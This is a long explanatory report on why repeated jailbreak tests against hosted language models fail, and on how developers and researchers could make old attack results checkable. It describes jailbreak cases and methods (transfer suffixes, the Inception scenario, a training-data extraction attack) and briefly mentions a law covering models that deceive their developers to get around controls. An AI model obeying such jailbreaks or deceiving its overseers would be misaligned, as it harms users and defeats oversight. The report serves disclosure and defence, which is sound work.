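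A dated model version is supposed to prevent this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a version as a signal that the developer will keep serving the same model, but points out that users have "no practical way to verify this consistency".

A developer can change the system around a model without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did this when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, which hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A tester who sent the same request to "Fable 5" in early June and again in July would have tested two different systems, and the second answer might have come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced the change, but if a developer made such a change silently, the version name would stay the same.

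The system prompt can change in the same way. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using xAI's Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A jailbreak test run during one of those incidents would have measured a system that xAI had not meant to offer.

A researcher should still record the dated model version, because a repeated test is very hard to interpret without it. But the version identifies only one layer of the system, and a filter in another layer may have stopped the attack.

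### Why a repeat fails

If an attack works in one test and fails in the next, the developer may have patched it, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

| Cause | What changed | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The developer acted on a report of the attack | Harmless inputs that resemble the attack now fail too, soon after the report |
| Unrelated retraining | The weights, for some other purpose | Answers to ordinary prompts also change |
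| Rerouting | A different model handles some or all requests | The attack still works through another product or at another time |
| Retirement | The developer withdrew the tested version | An error, or a newer version under the general name |
| Chance | Nothing | The attack succeeds again after more attempts |
| Error in the original | Nothing | The full records do not support the claim, or the attack also fails on the original system |

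Much of this evidence is ambiguous. A developer that patches by retraining also changes answers to ordinary prompts, so the patch looks like unrelated retraining. Several causes can also be present at once, for example when a developer retires a model version and adds a classifier to its successor.

The original paper can overstate an attack's success rate through ordinary errors. A researcher who tries many suffixes and reports the best one will tend to overstate its success rate, because that suffix was probably a little lucky. A judge that counts any answer without an apology as a success will count some failed attacks as jailbreaks, so a second tester with a better judge would get a lower rate on exactly the same system.

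404 Media faced this ambiguity in 2023, when its reporter tried the repeated-word attack and ChatGPT refused. The article does not give the number of attempts or the model used. Its statement that OpenAI had patched the flaw is the reporter's account of what the researchers wrote, and OpenAI had not commented.

A patch is still the best explanation for ChatGPT's refusal. Retirement doesn't explain it, because other testers were still using GPT-3.5 at the time. Chance is also unlikely, because when this attack fails by chance, the model should keep repeating the word, as it did for The Decoder on OpenAI's API. However, retraining or rerouting could also have produced the refusal, and the reporter had no way to rule them out.

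The reporter also searched the web for the text that the researchers said ChatGPT had produced, which was more useful than repeating the attack. Passages from their published examples turned up word for word. This match is evidence for the claim about ChatGPT's past behavior, regardless of how ChatGPT behaved that week. It does not prove where the text came from, since anyone can copy a web page, but ChatGPT is very unlikely to have invented the passages. ChatGPT's refusal was evidence only of how it behaved when the reporter tried the attack. The claim about the class of attacks stayed open until January, when Dropbox succeeded with a variant.

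### Detecting a change from outside

A failed repeat would be much easier to interpret if the tester could show that the system had changed. Sending the same prompt before and after a suspected patch, with randomness switched off, is not enough to show this, because the answers can differ even if the model is the same. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared hosted versions of two open-weight models with copies the researchers ran themselves. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

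Testers therefore compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one set of answers from a reference and another from the system under test, using the same prompts and settings. They then estimate the distance between the two sets:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

Here *a* and *a′* are two reference answers to a prompt, *b* and *b′* are two answers from the system under test, and *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets agree about as often as answers from the same set, and *D* is close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a value of *D*, the tester can pool the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate *D* for each split. If very few splits produce a value as large as the original, the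 systems probably differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a real difference, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, about three times out of four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

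That audit used Llama's public weights as its reference. For a closed model, the only possible reference is a sample that someone collected from the same service before the change. A journalist who hears about an attack after the patch has nothing to compare the model's current output with.

Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on computer code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original model. Their test detected the difference more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the new training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Retraining a model to refuse a jailbreak might therefore change its ordinary prose enough for a tester to notice without sending any attacks or breaking any terms of service.

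However, such a test would probably miss a new classifier, which lets ordinary prompts through to the unchanged model behind it. To detect the classifier, a tester would have to send attacks, or harmless inputs that resemble them, both before and after the change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that passing this test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. Wikipedia passages are therefore reasonable for detecting retraining but poorly suited to detecting the filters that developers can install within days.

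### Cheaper tests and their blind spots

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the method. Its statistical power stayed below 20% on smaller models, though they studied only one kind of compression, which may explain part of the gap. The test worked better on a larger model, but when the service sent only 20% of requests to the compressed version, the test's power was no higher than its false-alarm rate of about 5%.

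Partial changes of about that size do happen. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites the episode as a reason to monitor services. Someone repeating a jailbreak during those weeks might have reached the faulty system on one attempt and the normal one on the next.

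Monitoring is much cheaper when a service also returns the model's probabilities. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent each service a single letter every hour, asked for one token in reply, and tracked the average log probabilities of the most likely tokens. On small open models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text test.

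They followed 189 endpoints (a model as one provider serves it) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, mostly in open-weight models that other companies host. They flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14, on Grok 4. GPT-4o showed a change on Microsoft's Azure, so a model can change at one host and not at another under the same name. The OpenAI result is decent evidence that the weights behind its version names did not change during those months. It is hardly evidence about jailbreak filters, because the letter "x" should not trigger them.

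Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that did not offer log probabilities. The measurements can also stop working. In September 2025 OpenAI blocked one-token checks of GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 tokens of output. The requirement did not apply to requests through OpenAI's own API.

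The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only text. It looks for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place. Suppose a small change to the model moves one of two tied tokens ahead by a score of Δ. At temperature *T*, ignoring all other tokens, its probability becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

With Δ = 0.02, the probability at a temperature of 1 moves from 50% to only 50.5%, a shift too small to notice without a huge sample. At a temperature of 0.01, it jumps to 88%. For prompts without a near-tie, a low temperature instead hides small changes, because the model picks the same token before and after. The researchers find useful prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. They tested 131 endpoints, found such prompts for most of them, and put the cost at one-thirtieth that of earlier text-only methods.

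### Why the tests do not reveal the cause

All of these methods test whether two sets of outputs came from the same source, so they can't explain why the source changed. New weights, compressed weights, an edited system prompt, a different type of chip and a routing mistake can all shift the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately do not separate these causes, since any of them can invalidate a repeat of an experiment. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project that recorded ChatGPT's answers daily and monthly, also did not address why they changed.

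Testers can sometimes infer what changed from the pattern in the outputs. On one small model hosted by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably meant a superficial change in how the system converts text into tokens. More often, testers have to ask. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

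Newer methods can do a little more than detect a substitution. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines services that pass requests on to other companies' models, and presents a method meant to identify which model is answering and estimate what share of requests a substitute handles. This could help with rerouting. It could also help researchers who repeat a test through an unofficial seller to save money, because they may be testing the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that one such seller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers from the official one, so a jailbreak that failed there might never have reached OpenAI's model.

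A tester can identify a substituted model only by comparing it with models already on file. A quietly patched version of the same model won't be among them unless somebody sampled it knowing which version it was. Even a perfect match would show only which model was answering, not whether the developer had changed it to block an attack or retrained it for other reasons.

### Two illustrations of a failed repeat

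The numbers in these examples are made up to show the reasoning and do not describe any real attack.

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and a second tester makes 100 independent attempts on an unchanged system. The probability that they all fail is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

About one careful tester in eight would therefore see no successes and might conclude that the developer had fixed the problem. A tester would need 149 attempts to bring that risk below 5%. Rates this low are realistic. Evertz and colleagues measured 1% on the oldest of their GPT-4o versions, and at that rate 100 attempts would all fail more than a third of the time.

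Now suppose a reader is 80% confident that a published finding was true when the researchers made it. A repeat would certainly fail if the finding was false. If it was true, the repeat fails with probability *q*, which depends on what has happened to the system since. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence after a failed repeat should be

$$\frac{0.8\,q}{0.8\,q + 0.2}$$

| Situation | *q* | Confidence after a failed repeat |
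|---|---|---|
| The developer has probably patched the system | 90% | 78% |
| The system is unchanged | 5% | 17% |
| Either situation is equally likely | 47.5% | 66% |

A failed replication is strong evidence against a finding if the system is unchanged, but very weak evidence if the developer has probably patched it, because a true finding would usually fail then too. After a silent patch, a reader who believes the system is unchanged will lower their confidence in the finding to 17% when 78% would be reasonable, and will think worse of researchers who were probably right.

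The reader also needs to know how reliable the attack was. If it worked only 2% of the time and the tester made 100 attempts, there is about a 13% chance that all of them would fail even on an unchanged system. With *q* at 13%, confidence should fall to 35% rather than 17%.

More repeats help only if the failures are independent. If the system hasn't changed, a second tester's failure would lower the 17% to about 1%. But on a patched system, the filter that stopped one tester will stop the next one too, so the reader learns hardly more from ten failures than from one.

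## What the public record can prove, and how to make it checkable

After a patch, readers can judge a finding only from the evidence that remains. How much remains depends largely on what the researcher and the developer did before the patch.

### Evidence that outlasts a patch

| Evidence | What it can prove about the closed system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and saved outputs | The attack worked at least once, if the outputs are genuine | The researcher chose which outputs to keep and publish |
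| Tests by outsiders before the patch | The attack also worked for someone with no stake in the paper | Outsiders usually make only a few attempts |
| The open-weight half of the experiment | Nothing directly, though it makes the researcher's account more plausible | The surrogate is a different model |
| The developer's logs and old versions | Almost everything, including the success rate | Only the developer has them, and it may have deleted them |
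| The developer's acknowledgement | The attack worked, and perhaps when it stopped working | Most are brief, and many developers never give one |

Saved outputs are most convincing when they contain something the researcher could not have made up. Nasr and colleagues, for example, could match ChatGPT's output against text on the web. The output of an ordinary jailbreak can't be checked this way, because anyone can write a harmful answer, or get one from another model, and attribute it to GPT-4.

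Proving that an attack worked is also much easier than proving how often it worked. One genuine transcript shows that a model complied once. To check that the 2023 suffixes worked against GPT-4 on 46.9% of requests, a reader would need the answers to all 388 requests, including the refusals. Willison's test on the day the paper came out is good independent evidence that ChatGPT was vulnerable to a published string, but it doesn't verify the 46.9% figure, which still depends on the researchers' own table.

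Willison could run that test only because the team published before the companies had blocked the strings. Coordinated disclosure protects users better, but the attack has usually stopped working by the time anyone else reads the paper. A researcher can avoid this problem by asking a second team to repeat the test privately before the fix, then reporting the result in the paper.

Anyone can still rerun a transfer attack on the open-weight models used to develop it, which is an advantage over attacks found directly on a closed model. But the claim about GPT-4 depends on the attack transferring to it, and a patch makes that transfer untestable.

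The developer's logs may show which version received each request on the day of the test and what the system answered, but they are useful only if somebody keeps them. The European Union's Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", so it calls for developers to document that information in advance. A jailbreak report raises the same problem, but the researcher can tell the developer exactly which records to keep.

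When a company confirms an attack, the confirmation is strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest. For example, the text Dropbox recovered was only a weak match for known training data, and OpenAI's reported confirmation was better evidence of what the text was than the text itself. A company benefits from denying an attack or announcing that its fix blocks 99% of attempts, so readers can reasonably ask for the test results behind those claims.

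### Two opposite errors

It is a mistake to cite an old success rate as if it described the current product. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* came close to this in 2026 when it cited the 2023 rates. The error exaggerates the danger of systems that may have improved a great deal. It also lets developers make the whole concern seem outdated by showing that the number is old.

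The opposite error is to treat a failed repeat as a refutation. In the earlier illustration, a failure on a system that the developer had probably patched should have lowered a reader's confidence only from 80% to 78%. This error is unfair to researchers who tell the developer first. The faster the developer acts on their report, the sooner their result becomes impossible to repeat, whereas an unreported attack may remain reproducible for months.

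Adding the date, the version and the number of attempts prevents most of this:

| Careless statement | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "The suffix attack breaks GPT-4 47% of the time" | In July 2023, at least one of four suffixes broke GPT-4 on 46.9% of 388 requests |
| "We tried the attack and it failed, so the paper was wrong" | The attack failed 100 times on the current version, which the developer may have changed since the paper |
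| "The companies fixed it" | The published strings had apparently stopped working by early August 2023, but new strings from the same method still worked |

### Missing attacks and missing fixes

Counting many public cases does not reliably resolve the uncertainty about any one case, because the public cases are only some of the attacks that researchers find. The reasons people have for publishing or withholding an attack also affect the count.

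Let *f* be the share of reported attacks that developers fix. Let *a* be the chance that a fixed attack becomes public, and *b* the chance that an unfixed one does. The share of public attacks with a fix is then

$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers fix 70% of reported attacks. If most researchers wait for a fix before publishing, 20% of the fixed attacks and 5% of the unfixed ones might become public, and the fix rate in the public record would be about 90%. If NDAs keep the fixed attacks secret while frustrated researchers publish the ones that developers ignored, those shares might be 5% and 20%, and the fix rate in the public record would be about 37%.

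Both kinds of selection occur in two cases described earlier that did not involve transfer attacks. McDonald and Bar Or named only the providers that had fixed the Whisper Leak flaw, so the fix rate among providers named in their account of the responses is 100%. The prompt injection competition's organisers published only attacks that had failed to transfer to closed models, so a reader who counted the published attacks would wrongly conclude that closed models were immune.

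Public counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak through OpenAI's private programme may never be able to mention it, whereas Google has no jailbreak programme, and so no programme rules to stop a finder from posting one online. A higher public count of jailbreaks for Google might therefore reflect this difference in confidentiality. Silent patches also distort the count of fixes, because a company that repairs many flaws without saying so looks the same as one that repairs none.

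Even a complete list would need an agreed way of counting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. They do not say whether any of that research relied on an open-weight model. If the combinations exploit the same few weaknesses, one good fix could remove dozens of jailbreaks, and the developer could truthfully report either one fix or dozens.

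### Withheld prompts

Researchers who publish often leave out the attack itself. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an open-weight Llama model to write attacks and aimed it at Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Because the Llama model attacked the closed models directly, this is a comparison case, not a transfer attack. Owiredu-Ashley withholds the attack prompts and two of the five harmful objectives, but promises to release the conversation logs, the scores and the judges' reasons.

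A reader with the logs can recount the result, four jailbreaks in 15 conversations (26.7%). They can also judge the answers again, which is useful because the three judges were the same closed models as the targets and may have changed too. But nobody can send the original prompts to a later version. The result is also very imprecise because there were only 15 conversations. A standard 95% interval, treating the conversations as independent, runs from about 11% to 52%, so a later test could find half or about twice the original rate without contradicting it.

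Withholding prompts gives uneven protection. A working prompt for a weapons question could do serious harm if it spread. In this case, however, Owiredu-Ashley also describes the attacking model as part of the release, and anyone who can run it can produce new prompts. This helps others check whether the method works, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. The same is true of transfer attacks with public search code.

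*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) gives its prompts in abstracted form, along with the scoring rules. Schwarz tested commercial models directly and, here too, used a small open model only as a baseline. A second tester can rebuild the general idea of a prompt, but the rebuilt version may fail because its wording differs from the original.

The paper reports dates better than most papers do. It states that all measurements come from 20 August to 10 September 2025 and calls them a snapshot. It also names the models, although "gpt-4o" and "Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct" each cover more than one version. A reader can use the dates to look up the Phi-3 version in Microsoft's public history, but has to rely on OpenAI's records for the GPT-4o version.

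Withholding material is easiest to defend when someone other than the researcher has all of it. The competition's organisers gave their complete set of attacks to government institutes, so at least two outside bodies could check the claims. If the prompts exist only on the researcher's computer, readers have to take the success rate on trust.

### The CERT/CC advisory as a record

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) advisory VU#667211, published on 25 April 2025, is an independent record that is informative but leaves questions open. It covers the two jailbreaks that prompted DeepSeek's reply. One uses a fictional scenario (called Inception), and the other asks the model how not to respond. The advisory serves here only as a comparison for transfer attacks.

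| Question | What the advisory records | What a reader still can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reporters find? | A general description of both jailbreaks | The wording, the number of attempts and the success rate |
| Which services did the jailbreaks affect? | Eight for Inception, and the same list without Meta AI for the other | The model versions, the settings and the test dates |
| When did the vendors hear? | 6 March for five vendors, 18 March for Meta, 8 April for X | Whether Microsoft heard at all |
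| Who replied? | A statement from DeepSeek, and none from the six other vendors listed | Whether any of the six replied privately |
| Who changed their service? | "Various affected vendors" | Which vendors, when, and in which layer |

The advisory's dates are its most valuable part. An organisation with no product to defend recorded when it notified each vendor, so OpenAI, for example, could not plausibly claim to have learned of the jailbreaks from the press. The dates also show that five vendors had 50 days' notice before publication, while Meta had 38 and X had 17.

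The weakest part of the CERT/CC advisory is the sentence about solutions, which claims that various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The only statement printed is DeepSeek's, which does not announce a specific change. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no entry among the vendors. CERT/CC may have received information that it could not publish, but nothing in the public advisory supports the claim for any particular company.

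The public knows that some vendors made changes because of the reports, but Claude and Gemini users cannot tell whether their chatbot's vendor was among them. Someone who tries Inception on Claude today and gets a refusal still can't tell whether Anthropic patched it, because the advisory does not identify the version that failed. CERT/CC last revised the advisory four days after publishing it.

### Flaw reports and FLARE-AI

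A standard form could have filled several of these gaps at the start. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors for an AI Flaw Report. The reporter would identify the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates and add tags that help the developer prioritise. For flaws in a model's outputs, the reporter would also measure how often the bad outputs occur for relevant prompts.

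These fields cover most of what a second tester needs. The timestamps and the system's identity would have resolved the questions about versions that CERT/CC's advisory leaves open, and the frequency measure would have shown whether a jailbreak works every time or worked only once. A report written before the patch is also better evidence than a paper written a year later, because the researcher doesn't yet know how the developer will respond. But it is still one person's account, and submitting the form doesn't oblige the developer to confirm it.

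The same proposal includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports, send them to every affected company, and set a waiting period before public disclosure. According to Myers, writing for Stanford University, the team planned a prototype website for the reports and was discussing a pilot of the centre with partners.

The website launched in July 2026 as FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form from the research organisation MITRE. Developers said that to fix a flaw they needed to know which version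 of the model was involved and how it was accessed, yet most forms had no standard field for any detail about the model beyond its name.

The survey also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. A lack of sharing is hard to prove from outside, because private sharing would not appear in the public record, but the finding fits other signs that companies rarely warn each other about the attacks they fix.

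A reporter using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it shows only the relevant questions, up to 30, of which six are compulsory. It then produces a file that other software can read, and the reporter chooses who should get it.

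*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The reporting tool it presents could save a lot of effort when a transfer attack works on several companies' products. At launch, though, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

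FLARE-AI also does not create a public record by itself. It stores no reports centrally, partly because a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. If a developer receives a report and patches silently, the public learns nothing new unless the reporter or a recipient publishes a copy. Longpre and colleagues describe the tool as a way to coordinate, not to comply with reporting laws. Its main contribution to checking old results is therefore the dated, structured file the researcher keeps.

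### Dated acknowledgements from developers

The easiest way to make a result checkable after the attack has been patched is for the developer to confirm it. A useful notice would need only a few facts, such as "On 3 June we reproduced a reported jailbreak on version X. On 9 June we added a classifier that blocks it. We have not changed the model." Readers would then know that the attack worked, that a repeat on 10 June should fail, and that the model may still have the underlying weakness.

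This would take a developer little extra work, because its engineers have to establish most of these facts to fix the flaw. The Code of Practice already asks developers to keep a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation for each update to their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage severe risks. A public changelog for safeguards could use the same format.

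Developers will object, understandably, that a notice invites lawsuits, but a company that stays silent and is later found out may look worse. They may also worry about helping attackers, though a date and a version number would hardly do that. A voluntary changelog has a harder problem, which is that companies might list only the fixes that make them look diligent.

### Cryptographic commitments

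A researcher who has to keep an attack secret can still prove later that the evidence existed before the patch. The method uses a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The commitment is

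$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where *m* is the file, *r* is a long random string placed in front of it, and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. The random string stops anyone from guessing likely contents and checking whether the hash matches.

1. On the day of the test, the researcher saves the prompts, all the answers, the version names and the settings in one file.
2. The researcher publishes *c* somewhere that records the date reliably. It reveals nothing useful about the attack.
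3. After the fix, the researcher releases the file and *r*, or shows them to a trusted reviewer.
4. Anyone with the file recalculates *c* and compares it with the published value.

A match proves that the file existed on that date and that nobody has altered it since, so the researcher cannot have adjusted the results after learning that no one could repeat them. The process takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

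A commitment does not prove that the contents are true, because a researcher can invent a transcript and then make a valid commitment to it. Researchers could also commit to 20 files and reveal only the one with the best result, so they should announce in advance how many tests they plan and account for every commitment.

If a developer's API digitally signed each answer together with the request, the time and the model version, a researcher could later prove that the developer's system had produced that answer. Developers may be reluctant to provide proof of their own failures. Signed answers could also show only that an attack worked, not how often, because a researcher could leave out the refusals.

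### Access to retired versions

The most direct way to settle a dispute about an old result is to run the attack again on the old system. Later testers could measure the success rate again, over as many attempts as they like, and could find errors in the original paper that record-keeping would not expose.

Whether outsiders can check for a silent patch currently depends on which old versions the developer still sells. Developers could keep retired versions available to vetted researchers for perhaps two or three years. OpenAI has made special arrangements for researchers before, such as letting Nasr and colleagues fine-tune GPT-4.

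Storing the weights costs little compared with training them. Running them costs more than storing them, since an old model may need old software and takes up hardware that could serve paying customers. The developer would also have to keep the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules, because they were part of the system the researcher attacked. Testing a model without its old filters could make a 2026 attack look far more effective than it was.

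The main objection to an archive is that it is unsafe, because it preserves systems with known vulnerabilities. Someone who gained access could use a jailbreak that the developer has blocked for everyone else. The added risk is very small for an old chatbot that is weaker than today's open-weight models, but a model that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may pose enough risk that only the developer and a government institute should have access.

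### Retests by government institutes

In 2026, for example, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. It was able to compare the system before and after a known change, which no ordinary researcher can do once a patch is in place. The case is only a comparison, but the same arrangement would suit transfer attacks equally well.

The public learned much less than CAISI did, because Anthropic's summary of the finding gave no success rates. The retest is good evidence that governments can get this kind of access, but it tells us little about how well the classifier works. CAISI could have published two success rates and a test date without revealing the technique.

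Government testers may also have more influence than private ones, because companies would find a government institute's results harder to dismiss. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even when Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds a problem, companies dispute its severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

The work needs scarce specialists and secure facilities, so institutes will probably reserve it for threats to national security rather than jailbreaks that make a chatbot insult people. CAISI's independence is also a concern, because it belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Fable 5. A second institute in another country could reduce that concern, if the developer and both governments agreed.

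### A clearing house that reports time to fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them against a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to respond before the researcher could publish. The organisation would then pay a bounty from a fund the developers contributed to, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

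A clearing house would do more than the other remedies to correct the biased counts, because it would also record reports that developers ignored. For example, if a developer fixes three flaws in 5, 10 and 15 days and leaves two others open for 200 days, its average time to fix is 10 days when the open ones aren't counted. The clearing house should therefore publish the number and age of open reports beside any average.

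It would also need to define a fix. If blocking the submitted prompt counts as one, a developer can get an excellent score with narrow filters like the one Dropbox bypassed. It would be more informative to record both when the reported prompt stopped working and when the system first withstood new variants. Finding the second date requires continued testing, which would probably be the largest expense.

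The clearing house could still see only what people sent it. A developer that encouraged reports might therefore appear to have a worse model than one whose terms scared researchers away. Developers would also be paying the organisation that grades them, and attackers would want its files. These problems seem manageable, since CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure for ordinary software since 1988, but its 2025 advisory shows that a coordinator can't publish a date that vendors never provide.

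### What the reporting laws cover

A law could require developers to provide those dates. Europe, California and New York have new rules for reporting AI incidents, but these would rarely apply to a jailbreak that a researcher found and the developer patched before anyone was hurt.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Code is voluntary and developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since August. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has an unofficial copy of California's law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines an incident the same way as California's law, as shown in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

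| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Serious harm to infrastructure, health, rights, property or the environment, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm of specified kinds, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way | Same as California |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
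| Can the public read the report? | Confidentiality rules apply | No, only yearly combined figures from 2027 | No, only yearly combined figures from 2028 |
| Must the developer report a patched jailbreak that harmed nobody? | Probably not | No | No |

The answer is least certain for Europe. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists reporting triggers that all involve actual or reasonably suspected harm, and the law firm BCLP describes a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Latham & Watkins, another firm, finds the Code's reporting criteria unclear. A plain jailbreak in a researcher's test does not seem to require a report. An attack like Imprompter could require one if criminals had used it to steal people's data, but the demonstration alone probably would not.

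According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a European incident report includes the timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective actions. That is much of what a later reader would want. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But it sends all of these to the authorities, so the public might still not learn of the patch.

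California's definition has four parts. Two cover death or injury after someone tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not apply to a jailbreak, in which a person deceives the model. The federal government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, but nothing public suggests that the jailbreak would have required a report in California.

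The law could still affect what developers say about jailbreaks. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company could violate the law by announcing that no working biological jailbreak existed when it knew of one, but probably not by patching the jailbreak and saying nothing.

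The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Developers play down jailbreaks by arguing that the information is already available, but they could not rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's model or an open-weight model gives the same answer.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the state offices. Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Both provisions apply to jailbreaks only if jailbreaks count as incidents.

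New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which that bill repealed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says a developer would have had to disclose the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", or unauthorised use of a model, if either provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have qualified, even if the developer had patched it within a day. The disclosure needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short description, so the developer could have filed it without revealing the prompt.
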